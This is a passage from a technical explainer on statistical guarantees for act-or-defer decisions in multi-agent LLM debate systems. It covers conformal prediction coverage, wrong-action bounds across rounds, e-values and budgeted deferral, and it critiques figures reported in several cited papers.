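Coverage counts every set, including sets of seven answers that would be hard-pressed to miss the right one. The system uses only the sets with one answer. If it looks at a single round chosen in advance, a wrong action requires a one-answer set that misses the correct answer, and at most a share α of all sets miss. The wrong-action rate is therefore at most α. Dividing by the automation rate gives the limit on errors among the cases it acts on:

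error rate among acted-on cases ≤ α / automation rate

In the first round at α = 0.05, 74.9% of mathematics questions had a one-answer set, so the limit on their error rate was 0.05/0.749, or 6.7%. The observed error rate was 3.6% (18 of 506). In law, only 1.5% of questions had a one-answer set, so the formula gives a limit above 300%, which doesn't constrain the error rate. All eight of those law answers happened to be right.

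One-answer sets were less reliable in the fourth round in law. The paper's percentages imply that 18 of the 551 questions had a one-answer set and that 4 of those 18 answers were wrong, an error rate of 22%. Coverage across all 551 questions was still 96.4% because the other 533 sets contained about seven answers each and nearly always included the right one.

*Why Consensus Is Not Correctness in Multi-Agent AI*, an essay on the website of co-author Jae Oh Woo, therefore overstates the guarantee with its claim that when the system chooses to act, "its probability of being wrong is bounded". The formula above does bound this probability, but the bound is useless for law, and most readers would take the claim to mean a bound of α.

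For tasks with two possible answers, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues replace the upper limit with an exact error rate. A set with both answers never misses and an empty set always does, so the remaining misses come from one-answer sets. If 5% of all sets miss, 1% are empty and 40% contain one answer, the error rate among the one-answer sets is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.40, or 10%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used several incorrect versions of this formula. They also show that an operator who relies on one fixed calibration set needs a second parameter for the chance that the calibration set was an unlucky draw. With ten options, sets of two or more answers can also miss, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

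Coverage can also be uneven within a subject. If 90% of the questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 99% of the time, the hard questions need only 59% coverage for the average to reach 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the score in step 2 tends to favor easy groups in this way. An alternative score adds up the probabilities from the most probable option down to the correct answer. With pooled probabilities of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.08, the second option would score 0.92. Wang and colleagues define a score of this kind for debates but leave comparing the two scores to future work.

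*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes another score, which balances a small average set size against a high share of one-answer sets. This score could raise the automation rate at the same coverage and so tighten the limit above, but the guarantee would still apply to the same quantity.

Other methods change the guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes conformal risk control, which bounds the average of some other loss, such as the rate of false negatives, when coverage is the wrong measure. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) describes how to control errors among the sets an operator selects because they are small or otherwise useful, and *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) continues that work. Controlling errors among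 selected sets is closer to what an operator needs for act-or-defer decisions, since those sets are the ones that lead to action.

Kostka and Chudziak (2026) pursue a similar aim in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, using a group of language models to check factual claims. They lower a claim's score when the models disagree about the facts, then calibrate a threshold to limit the expected share of wrong claims among those the system accepts. With that share limited to 2%, their method reached a recall of 71.7%, compared with 47.4% for simpler baselines. These figures come from fact-checking, so they do not show how the method would perform on exam questions.

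### Coverage, automation and accuracy by subject

The results below are for α = 0.05. Coverage and set size are from the fourth round. The last two columns describe a live system that acts as soon as a round produces a one-answer set. The coverage guarantee does not apply to this procedure.

| Subject | Pooled probability needed to stay in the set | Coverage | Average set size | Automation rate | Acted-on accuracy |
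|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.260 | 94.5% | 1.01 | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| Physics | 0.027 | 94.2% | 1.27 | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| Chemistry | 0.010 | 95.6% | 1.81 | 78.8% | 96.6% |
| Economics | 0.020 | 93.6% | 1.65 | 73.9% | 92.9% |
| Psychology | 0.017 | 93.5% | 2.45 | 54.1% | 94.9% |
| Engineering | 0.005 | 95.0% | 3.84 | 52.6% | 94.5% |
| Health | 0.008 | 95.6% | 4.13 | 34.2% | 91.4% |
| Law | 0.003 | 96.4% | 6.91 | 6.2% | 88.2% |

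Coverage is nearly the same across subjects, but the automation rate varies with difficulty. In law, the leading answer is right only about two times in three, so the set must include most of the ten options to reach 95% coverage. In mathematics, the leading answer is right 94% of the time, so reaching 95% rarely requires adding a second one.

The accuracies here combine the paper's results for each round. Wang and colleagues report a slightly higher range, 90.0% to 96.8%, which excludes actions in the fourth round, as does their comparison with consensus stopping. In that comparison, the largest difference was in law, where the conformal rule was right in 90.0% of the cases it acted on and consensus stopping in 67.9%. But consensus stopping settled 87.7% of the law questions before the final round. Most of the conformal rule's gain comes from declining to answer, and Wang and colleagues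 call it a selection effect. In mathematics, where the two rules act on almost the same share of cases, the conformal rule was 0.3 percentage points less accurate.

Coverage also stayed close to the target on LogiQA and GPQA, whose questions have four options. The average fourth-round set contained 3.00 options on LogiQA and 2.75 on GPQA, so the system could seldom act. Having fewer options did not make the debates much easier to settle.

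The second trio of agents, with Nova Pro in place of Qwen-3 32B, clearly missed the 95% coverage target in one subject, physics, where coverage was between 90.5% and 92.6%. For a random split of 1,299 questions, coverage should have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the lowest figure is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues describe the test half in one appendix as the second half of each subject's dataset. The two halves could have differed systematically if the questions were in some order, but they report elsewhere that they shuffled the data.

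### Why a stricter setting makes the sets swell

An operator who finds 95% coverage too weak might set α to 0.01. For engineering, the threshold would then be the 481st of 484 scores, with only three calibration cases above it. If the agents gave the correct answer a pooled probability of zero in as few as four of those cases, the threshold is 1, and the set for every new question includes all of its options.

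Debate produces more cases in which the correct answer has almost no probability, because agents can converge on a wrong one. At α = 0.05 or 0.10, most of these cases lie above the threshold and do not affect it, but at α = 0.01 they determine it. Wang and colleagues call this threshold saturation. Because of it, further debate can make the sets larger even while it makes the answers more accurate.

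In law, the threshold rounded to 1.00 from the second round on, and the average set grew from 8.59 options to 9.20. In mathematics, the average set shrank from 3.25 options to 2.58 over three rounds and then grew to 4.03 in the fourth. A milder reversal appears even at α = 0.05, where the average set for health shrank from 3.73 options to 3.53 in the second round and then grew to 4.13 by the fourth.

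Wang and colleagues conclude that such sets are uninformative and that α between 0.05 and 0.10 works better. As lists of candidates, sets of eight or nine options out of ten are indeed of little use. As a rule for acting, however, the strict setting performed respectably. Adding up the results for all 4,158 test questions gives the following:

| α | Automation rate | Acted-on accuracy | Wrong-action rate |
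|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.5% | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 63.3% | 94.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.10 | 79.6% | 90.4% | 7.7% |

At α = 0.01, the system acted on 895 questions and got 8 wrong. About half of the 895 were in mathematics, and none were in law. If a wrong action costs 50 and a review costs 5, as in the earlier examples, the average cost per question is about 4.0 at α = 0.01, 3.5 at 0.05 and 4.9 at 0.10. Reviewing every question would bring the average to 5, and acting on every fourth-round answer would bring it to about 8. With these costs, 0.05 is the best of the three settings, but if errors were a few times more expensive, 0.01 would be best despite its larger sets.

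### How often the sets flag a wrong consensus

Wang and colleagues also examined how often the sets would reveal a wrong consensus. Of the 586 questions on which the agents were unanimously wrong in the fourth round, 480 (81.9%) were flagged because their set contained more than one answer at α = 0.05. Simple confidence thresholds flag a similar share. The sets also flagged 1,097 (31.9%) of the 3,434 questions on which the agents were unanimously right, so a reviewer of the flagged unanimous cases would find an error in about three in ten.

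| Questions | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Economics | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Psychology | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| LogiQA | 90.8% | 74.2% |
| GPQA | 87.3% | 61.6% |

A high percentage in the first column means little unless the one in the second is much lower. In law, the sets flagged nearly every consensus, right or wrong, and deferring every law question would have had nearly the same result without any debate. Law accounts for 158 of the 480 flagged errors. Without it, the shares flagged across the other seven subjects drop to 75.9% of wrong consensus and 24.8% of correct consensus. The sets still distinguish between the two in those subjects, most strongly in chemistry and physics.

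Mathematics has the opposite problem, in that the sets let through 31 of the 35 wrong agreements. An option needs a pooled probability of 0.26 to cause a deferral there, and agents that agree on an answer seldom give another option that much. The calibration is working as intended, because α = 0.05 permits an error rate of about 5%. An operator who wants fewer errors in mathematics has to choose a smaller α for it.

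The percentages imply that about 22% of unanimous answers on LogiQA and 32% on GPQA had a one-answer set. Roughly nine in ten of those were right on each benchmark, compared with three in four of all unanimous answers. Results were similar for the second trio of agents, with 77.4% of wrong consensus answers and 27.2% of correct ones flagged. Setting α to 0.10 for the original trio reduced the number of flagged errors from 480 to 325.

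Wang and colleagues have changed their account of what these numbers mean. The April 2026 version presented the flagged cases as prevented errors, which the conformal layer intercepted and forced into human review. Woo's essay makes the claim most directly, saying that 81.9% of wrong-consensus cases are "intercepted before automated action", and the ICML abstract also describes cases as intercepted. The October 2026 revision calls the figure a retrospective diagnostic. Its abstract now says that sets flag these cases "at the final round" and that the guarantee does not cover acting at the first one-answer set.

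The correction matters because a live system may act in the first or second round, when the set contains one wrong answer, and a larger set two rounds later comes too late. Had the system used only fourth-round sets, it would have taken 108 wrong actions, on the 106 unflagged wrong agreements and on 2 mathematics questions where the agents were split. The live rule took 138, so at least 30 of its wrong actions were on questions that the system would have deferred or answered correctly using the fourth-round set.

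The April version also divided the 480 flagged errors by those 2 extra mistakes and reported 240 errors prevented for each one introduced. The revision keeps the 240-to-1 ratio but describes it as the ratio of flagged cases to new wrong one-answer sets in the final round. The ratio still omits the method's main drawback, which is that the sets would also have sent 1,097 correct agreements to a reviewer.

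## Deciding again after every round

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage guarantee holds only for a single round that the operator picks in advance. But a live system acts as soon as a set contains only one answer, so different questions stop at different rounds.

### Why four checks are weaker than one

Suppose 100 questions go through four rounds, and in each round exactly five prediction sets miss the correct answer, so coverage is 95% in every round. The live rule takes at most five wrong actions if the misses fall on the same five questions each time, but it can take as many as 20 if they fall on five new questions in each round.

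This argument generalizes to the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. With four rounds at α = 0.05, the bound allows a wrong-action rate of up to 20%. To restore a 5% limit, the operator could set α to 0.0125 in each round. For engineering, which has 484 calibration cases, the threshold would then be the 479th-lowest score, with only five cases above it. This α is close to 0.01, where saturation makes the sets nearly useless as lists of candidates and the automation rate is only about a third of its level at α = 0.05.

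The live rule's observed wrong-action rates were far below these limits, at 3.3% for α = 0.05 and 0.2% for α = 0.01, where the union bound allows 4%. Misses overlap because a question that misleads the agents in one round usually misleads them in the next. Many of the sets that miss the correct answer contain several answers, so they lead to no action. Still, the live rule's wrong-action rate was 5.3% in mathematics and 5.2% in economics. Chance could explain this small excess over 5%, but the fixed-round guarantee does not rule out a larger one.

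### The questions that stay open

The live rule also becomes less accurate as the debate goes on. The table shows the accuracy of one-answer sets at α = 0.05, grouped by the round in which they first appeared. The question counts are calculated from the paper's cumulative percentages.

| First one-answer set | Economics | Physics | All eight subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 97.3% of 220 | 98.4% of 311 | 96.9% of 1,661 |
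| Second round | 87.5% of 56 | 92.8% of 221 | 93.0% of 739 |
| Third round | 75.0% of 20 | 88.9% of 27 | 86.0% of 164 |
| Fourth round | 75.0% of 16 | 100% of 8 | 82.9% of 70 |

This is a survivor effect. The system acts on easy questions early, so the questions still open are those on which the agents disagreed or hesitated. Third-round coverage in economics was 94.1%, but that is an average over all 422 questions, including the 276 on which the live system had already acted. It provides very little information about coverage on the 146 that were still open.

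The late rounds contain few cases, so the figures for single subjects are rough. The third round of economics had 15 right answers out of 20, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%, and the perfect score in the fourth round of physics comes from eight questions. The overall decline is more certain, and it also appears on LogiQA, where accuracy fell from 91% on about 630 questions in the first round to 81% on about 130 in the last two. With the second trio of agents, only 15 of 23 answers were right in the third round of physics.

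### Calibrating all the rounds together

Wang and colleagues mention simultaneous calibration as a possible remedy but do not work it out. A simple version follows from the ranking argument behind ordinary conformal prediction. The operator runs all four rounds on every calibration case and records the worst score that the correct answer received in any round. If the correct answer's pooled probabilities were 0.50, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, its worst score is 0.50. If the agents abandoned the correct answer and its probabilities were 0.40, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, its worst score is 0.99.

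The operator then sorts these worst scores and picks a threshold in the usual way. If whole debates are exchangeable, a new case's worst score is at or below the threshold at least 95% of the time. When it is, the correct answer is in the set in all four rounds. The system can therefore stop at any round, for any reason, and its wrong-action rate is still at most 5%.

Unlike the union bound, this method counts a miss only once, however many rounds it lasts. But every round has to use the same threshold, which is at least as high as the highest of the four separate ones. For engineering it would be at least 0.995. In the first round, an option with a pooled probability of 0.005 could then prevent action, whereas the separate first-round threshold excludes anything below 0.025. Rescaling the scores for each round would reduce this problem, but the operator would need extra data to choose the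 scales.

An operator can also treat the whole live rule as one procedure and count its wrong actions on fresh cases. Each case then gives a single result, no matter how many rounds it took. The engineering rule acted wrongly on 14 of 485 test questions, which puts its true rate of wrong actions below about 4.5% with 95% confidence. The mathematics rule acted wrongly on 36 of 676, for an upper limit of about 7%. These limits are valid for similar questions because the thresholds came from the other half of the data. However, repeatedly adjusting a rule and retesting it on the same cases brings back the problem of repeated checking.

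### A conformal method for several turns

*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents MiCP, a conformal method for a single model that works in turns, for example by searching for more documents before trying again. In each turn the model writes 15 answers, and software groups those with the same meaning. If the answers are concentrated enough in one group, the system stops. Otherwise it takes another turn, up to three in total.

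The main danger is stopping before the correct answer has appeared among the samples. MiCP therefore sets each turn's stopping threshold on calibration questions that are in exactly this position, so that only a chosen share α_t of them would stop. The shares have to satisfy

Σ (1 − c_t) × α_t ≤ (1 − c_final) × α

where c_t is the share of open questions that the model's samples can answer at turn t, and c_final is the share of all questions whose correct answer appears in any turn.

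Suppose α is 0.10 and the correct answer eventually appears for 80% of questions, so the right-hand side is 0.02. If c_t is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 over three turns, the operator can set α_t to 0.02 each time, which uses 0.010, 0.006 and 0.004. To stop earlier, the operator could set α_t to 0.03 in the first turn and 0.01 in each of the others, which uses 0.015, 0.003 and 0.002 and also adds up to 0.02. MiCP searches for a good split on a separate set of 300 questions.

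When the system stops, it builds a final set using the answers from all turns so far, keeping each group whose frequency exceeds a second calibrated threshold. If it has used all its turns, it adds the label "Can't Answer". With probability at least 1 − α, the set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer if the model ever produced it and "Can't Answer" if it never did.

Zhou and colleagues tested MiCP on five question-answering benchmarks with three models, and coverage met the target in nearly every setting. With Qwen3.5-9B, the average number of turns fell from 3 to between 1.8 and 2.7. But the final answer sets were large, averaging 5.6 answers on TriviaQA and 43 on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts.

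As with Conformal Social Choice, MiCP's guarantee applies to the set, not the action. MiCP is even less suited to act-or-defer decisions, because its final set accumulates answers from all the turns, while a debate system needs a set that shrinks to one answer. The proof also has a gap, because it treats calibration questions and new questions as exchangeable without addressing a difference between them. The same calibration questions determine both the stopping thresholds and the threshold for the final set, so each one affects when its own run stops, which a new question cannot do. Using separate calibration questions for the two kinds of threshold should fix this.

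### Tests that allow any stopping time

Scientists face the same problem when they check an experiment repeatedly and stop once the result looks significant. Ordinary p-values are not valid when an experiment is stopped this way. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes this as the central obstacle to sequential versions of one well-known calibration method. E-values avoid the problem. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

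The bettor starts with 1 and multiplies the running total by a new e-value after every round. Because the game is fair, the expected total never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the total ever reaches a level c is then at most 1/c, so a bettor who plans to quit at 20 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting there. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses this inequality to control errors under arbitrary stopping rules.

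For a debate, the hypothesis would be that a particular answer is wrong. The e-value for a round is the probability of what the agents did if the answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong, given everything they did before. In this invented case, the agents are highly confident in every round:

| Round | Probability if right | Probability if wrong | E-value | Running total |
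|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 6.0 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 6.5 |

To accept a wrong answer at most 5% of the time, the system acts only if the total reaches 20. The total never reaches 20 here because agents that were confident in one round will probably be confident in the next whether or not they are right, so their repeated confidence adds almost no evidence. A system that wrongly treated the rounds as independent would multiply 4 by 4 by 4 and act after the third round with a total of 64.

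This calculation assumes that the candidate answer stays the same. If the leading answer can change among ten options, the system has to test each of them, and the chances of accepting the nine wrong ones add up. Limiting the combined chance to 5% would then require a total of 180.

When both hypotheses are fully specified, this kind of test is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test without its lower boundary (*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, 2026). Adding the lower boundary back would let a debate system defer a hopeless case before the last round.

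*E-valuator* (2025) applies these tests to LLM agents that carry out a task in steps while a second model scores each step. It starts from the hypothesis that the run will succeed and raises an alarm when the evidence against success is strong enough. This limits the share of successful runs that it flags, so if an alarm sends the case to a reviewer, the guarantee limits unnecessary reviews, not wrong actions. To limit wrong actions, an act-or-defer system would have to start from the hypothesis that the answer is wrong.

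The two probabilities in each ratio also have to be estimated from past runs, and estimation errors weaken the guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a version of E-valuator that calibrates the alarm threshold instead of using 1/α. The error limit then holds only for most calibration samples, but this version can detect more failures.

*Learn then Bet* (2026) trains a monitor with an error budget based on betting to decide when to intervene in a coding agent's work. On a software-repair benchmark, the monitor saved 34.5% of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, with a false-positive rate of 13.6%. It raised the precision of the agent's output from 18.3% to 21.6%, so nearly four in five outputs were still wrong.

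### What another round is worth

Across the eight MMLU-Pro subjects, debate raised the accuracy of the majority answer by an average of 3.5 percentage points in the second round, 0.6 in the third and 0.3 in the fourth. Other groups have found similar limits. *MADIAVE* (2025), in which two agents extract product attributes, reports the best results after two or three rounds and slightly lower ones after four or five. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), more rounds before a vote reduced performance on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require implicit reasoning. *When Order Matters* (2026) found gains up to the fourth round, though only in a pilot with 50 science questions.

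*When Debate Helps* (2026) offers an explanation for the early gains. In the first round of its debates, the majority vote was wrong on an average of 7% to 8% of all questions even though some agent had proposed the correct answer. Discussion can correct these errors most easily, and they become rarer as the agents converge.

The value of a round depends on how many reviews it saves and how many errors it adds. If a wrong action costs 50 and a review costs 5, as in the earlier examples, acting is worthwhile only when at least 90% of the answers are right. At α = 0.05, the second round led to 739 actions, which saved 3,695 in reviews and cost 2,600 in errors. The net gain was 1,095, or about 0.44 for each of the 2,497 questions still open, so the round was worth running if it cost less than that per question.

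The third and fourth rounds together led to 234 actions, which saved 1,170 in reviews but cost 1,750 in errors. The system would have done better to defer every question still open after the second round, even without counting the roughly 10,000 model calls that the later rounds required. Stopping there would also have halved the number of checks, so the union bound would have allowed an α of 2.5% per round, instead of 1.25%, for the same 5% limit. The result could be different if errors cost less or if late rounds had stricter thresholds.

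### Rules for starting or prolonging a debate

Several research groups have built systems that debate only some questions, both to reduce cost and because debate can replace right answers with wrong ones. When *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) used debate on every case in a task about how arguments relate to one another, debate improved 249 predictions and worsened 236.

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) has one agent answer first and computes its confidence as the average probability of the tokens it wrote. If these probabilities are unavailable, the system asks the agent to state its confidence. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, three agents debate for two rounds and see one another's confidence scores. Eo and colleagues choose among thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 using a formula that rewards both accuracy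 and skipped debates.

On MuSR, the method needed about 1.4 model calls per question, compared with six for a full debate, at similar or better accuracy. On StrategyQA, it was less accurate than full debate with two of the five models. It would be dangerous as a rule for deciding when to act. With Llama-3.3 70B on MuSR, it averaged 1.02 calls, so it accepted almost every first answer. Its accuracy was 57.8%, and because it never defers, its wrong-action rate was 42.2%.

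Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, argue that confidence alone is a poor guide to when debate helps. Their system makes a single agent answer, argue for an alternative and rate its confidence in both. Software then extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words and readability scores, and a small neural network uses them to decide whether to start a debate. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets and tested it on six others. These are their results on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions:

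| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.6% | 653 |
| Debate Only When Necessary | 79.2% | 1,161 |
| iMAD | 82.0% | 1,300 |
| Standard debate on every question | 81.9% | 4,034 |
| GroupDebate (five agents in subgroups) | 80.2% | 16,832 |

The headline saving of 92% is relative to GroupDebate, and the saving over standard debate is 68%. The largest accuracy gain, 13.5 points over a single agent, was on school mathematics problems.

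iMAD's network is meant to skip debate both when the first answer is right and when it is wrong in a way that debate would not fix. Fan and colleagues count both as good decisions, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid wasted debates. But a system that limits wrong actions has to treat them in opposite ways, by acting on the first kind and deferring the second. On MedQA, iMAD accepted 86.5% of first answers without debate, and 17.7% of those were wrong.

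*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) examines how well a system can predict which questions need debate. It compares a single answer, a vote among three answers and a two-agent debate, each limited to 960 generated tokens. On 300 MuSiQue questions, always picking a method that gave the right answer, whenever one did, would have beaten the best single method by 14.0 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B and 13.7 with Ministral 3 8B.

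A practical rule captured little of this. It started a debate only when all three votes differed, and it gained 1.3 and 1.7 points, neither of them statistically significant. That is 11% and 19% of what a perfect choice between voting and debate would have gained. Their counts for Llama show why:

| Votes | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 127 | 17 | 18 |
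| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All three differed | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate does little harm on questions where the agents disagree, but the questions where it can correct a wrong answer are spread almost evenly over the three groups. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi report that 66% of these correctable questions had a unanimous wrong vote. That figure fits the counts only if it includes two-against-one votes, since the vote was unanimous on just 17 of the 47 questions (36%). They also asked the Llama model to criticise its own unanimous answers, and it changed all 127 of them. The wording of the prompt may have caused this, but either way the changes did not show which answers were wrong.

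*Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model, the moderator, to read the latest round and either continue the debate or stop it and give a final answer. The training uses reinforcement learning, with rewards for stopping when a debater has proposed the correct answer, continuing when none has, and answering correctly. With two Llama-3.1 8B debaters and up to five rounds, the trained moderator reached 67.2% accuracy on 500 exam questions from MMLU, compared with 61.8% for a majority vote and 61.6% for the same moderator without training.

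Most of this gain came from choosing better among the debaters' answers. The untrained moderator gave a wrong answer on 77 questions for which a debater had proposed the right one, and training reduced this to 15. On another 149 questions, no debater had proposed the right answer by the time the trained moderator stopped. Deferring would be a natural choice on those questions, but the moderator can only continue or stop, and it has to answer when the rounds run out.

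An operator could still save computation by applying any of these rules before a calibrated debate. Every answer the system accepts without debate would then also count as an action, so the calibration would have to cover that first check as well as the later rounds.

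## Acting within a declared budget for wrong actions

Conformal prediction controls how often a prediction set misses the correct answer, which limits wrong actions only indirectly. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer*, Wang and colleagues have the user declare a wrong-action budget, β, as a share of all cases. After each round, the system looks up past debates that had reached a similar point, cautiously estimates how often their answers were right, and acts if the estimate is high enough.

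### From a debate to a reliability bound

The method reduces each debate to a state of two numbers, the highest pooled probability and its lead over the second highest. After the third round of the falling-stone debate, these were 0.94 and 0.90. Software then replaces each number with its rank among the training cases, so a value at least as high as 60% of them becomes 0.60. This spreads out values crowded near 1, but identical values stay identical.

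The operator runs all four rounds on every calibration case in advance and records, for each round, the state and whether the leading answer was right. For a new case, the system does the following after each round:

1. It finds the k calibration debates with the most similar states at the same round, for k = 128, 256 and 512.
2. For each k, it computes the share of these neighbours whose leading answer was right.
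3. It subtracts a bias allowance, because the neighbours resemble the new case but do not match it exactly.
4. It subtracts a sampling allowance, because the neighbours may have been right unusually often by luck.
5. It keeps the highest of the three results as its reliability bound and acts if the bound is at least 1 − α. Otherwise it runs another round or, after the fourth, defers.

For a single k, the bound is

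L_k = q̂_k − b_k − √(log(T|K|/δ) / (2k))

where q̂_k is the share of neighbours that were right, b_k is the bias allowance, T is the number of rounds and |K| is the number of values of k. The last symbol, δ, is the accepted probability that luck makes a bound too high. With four rounds, three values of k and δ = 0.03, the logarithm is log(400), or about 5.99.

Here are invented figures for the third round of the falling-stone debate:

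| k | Neighbours right | Share right | Bias allowance | Sampling allowance | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 127 | 0.992 | 0.006 | 0.153 | 0.833 |
| 256 | 252 | 0.984 | 0.012 | 0.108 | 0.864 |
| 512 | 500 | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.0765 | 0.880 |

A small neighbourhood contains closer matches but provides less evidence. Here the largest neighbourhood gives the best bound, 0.880. A system with a threshold of 0.85 would act, and one with a threshold of 0.90 would run the fourth round.

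### Why the wrong-action rate stays within the budget

The threshold comes from dividing the budget into three parts:

β = δ + α + ε_act

Wang and colleagues set δ to 0.03. They reserve another 0.02 as ε_act, to cover information about the debate that the two-number state leaves out. The rest of the budget is α, the risk of error that the system accepts when it acts. A budget of 0.15 therefore leaves α = 0.10 and requires a reliability bound of at least 0.90.

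The guarantee depends on four assumptions. First, the calibration cases and new cases must be exchangeable, though the proof makes the stronger assumption that the calibration results are independent. Second, the state must depend only on what has happened in the debate so far. Third, the bias allowance must be at least as large as the true difference between the neighbours' average reliability and the new state's. Fourth, in any state that qualifies for action, the answer's probability of being right given the whole debate must be at most ε_act lower than its probability given the state alone.

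Let q be the true probability that the leading answer is right, given the round and the state. For one round and one k, the neighbours' results behave like k independent coin flips, possibly with different odds. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of right answers exceeds its expected value by more than c with probability at most e^(−2kc²). Setting e^(−2kc²) equal to δ/12 and solving for c gives the sampling allowance. The bias allowance covers any difference between the neighbours' expected share and q, so the bound exceeds q with probability at most δ/12.

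Four rounds and three values of k give 12 bounds. By the union bound, the probability that any of them exceeds q is at most δ. If none does, the system acts only when q is at least 1 − α. The probability that the answer is wrong is then at most α given the state, and at most α + ε_act given the whole debate. Adding δ to cover the case where some bound is too high gives β.

This proof allows the system to stop at any round, which the coverage guarantee for conformal sets does not. Repeated checking adds little to the sampling allowance, which depends on the number of checks only through a logarithm. With k = 512, a single check would need an allowance of 0.059, compared with 0.0765 for all 12 checks.

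The same reasoning limits the error rate among the cases on which the system acts, though less tightly:

error rate among acted-on cases ≤ α + ε_act + δ / automation rate

On MMLU-Pro with β = 0.15, the system acted on 29.8% of cases, so the limit is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03/0.298, or about 22%. The observed error rate was 2%.

### The smallest budget that permits action

The sampling allowance makes small budgets unusable. Even if all 512 neighbours were right and the bias allowance were zero, the bound would only reach 1 − 0.0765 = 0.9235, so the system can act only if α is at least 0.0765. Reserving another 0.05 for δ and ε_act raises the minimum budget to 0.1265.

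In the experiments with β = 0.10, the system deferred every case. Wang and colleagues explain that the threshold was too strict for any of the datasets to qualify. The system would have deferred every case even if its agents had never made a mistake, so no dataset could have qualified.

The paper gives the sampling allowance at k = 512 as 0.09 in one place, but its formula gives 0.0765, and its results agree with the formula. At a threshold of 0.91 on MMLU-Pro, the system still acted on 8.7% of cases, which an allowance of 0.09 would have permitted only with perfect neighbours and no bias allowance. At 0.93, above the formula's ceiling of 0.9235, it acted on none.

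The other two neighbourhood sizes need even larger budgets:

| k | Sampling allowance | Highest possible bound | Smallest workable β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.153 | 0.847 | 0.203 |
| 256 | 0.108 | 0.892 | 0.158 |
| 512 | 0.0765 | 0.9235 | 0.1265 |

At β = 0.15, only k = 512 can permit action, so choosing among three sizes increases the allowance without any benefit. A version that used only k = 512 acted on 33.2% of MMLU-Pro cases at this budget, compared with 29.8% for the version with all three. Including the other two sizes therefore reduced the number of automated cases by more than a tenth, although Wang and colleagues call the loss negligible.

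Dividing the budget differently helps a little. Reducing δ to about 0.005 would increase the sampling allowance but lower the smallest workable budget to about 0.112. In the paper's test at β = 0.15, reducing δ from 0.03 to 0.01 raised automation on MMLU-Pro from 29.8% to 35.7%.

Replacing Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any quantity between 0 and 1, with an exact binomial calculation would help much more. The exact calculation is possible because each answer is either right or wrong. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends always using it for such losses because it gives the most precise limit. With 512 perfect neighbours, it needs an allowance of 0.012 instead of 0.0765, which would lower the smallest workable budget to about 0.062. The calculation remains valid when the neighbours have different chances of being right, because unequal chances make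 such extreme results less likely.

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) shows the same problem in another setting. With 200 calibration cases, Hoeffding's inequality could not certify an error rate of 10% even for a perfect detector, while the exact method could do so after 73 cases without an error. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that a compromise, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, certifies everything the plain Hoeffding bound does, and sometimes more.

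At β = 0.15, a case can qualify only if at most 12 of its 512 neighbours were wrong, and with 12 errors the bias allowance has to be almost zero. Under the exact calculation, the same evidence would satisfy the 0.95 threshold that applies at β = 0.10. The debate system could therefore guarantee a wrong-action rate of at most 10%, instead of 15%, while acting on all the same cases.

Wang and colleagues also mention the empirical Bernstein inequality, a refinement that gives a smaller allowance when nearly all the neighbours agree. They keep Hoeffding's inequality for simplicity and describe the potential gain as modest. At k = 512 with 98% of neighbours right, however, their Bernstein formula gives an allowance of about 0.053, nearly a third smaller than Hoeffding's, and only cases with neighbours this reliable can qualify at β = 0.15.

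### Results at fixed budgets

The table shows the share of cases on which the system acted at three fixed budgets, with its accuracy on those cases in parentheses. All figures are averages over ten random splits.

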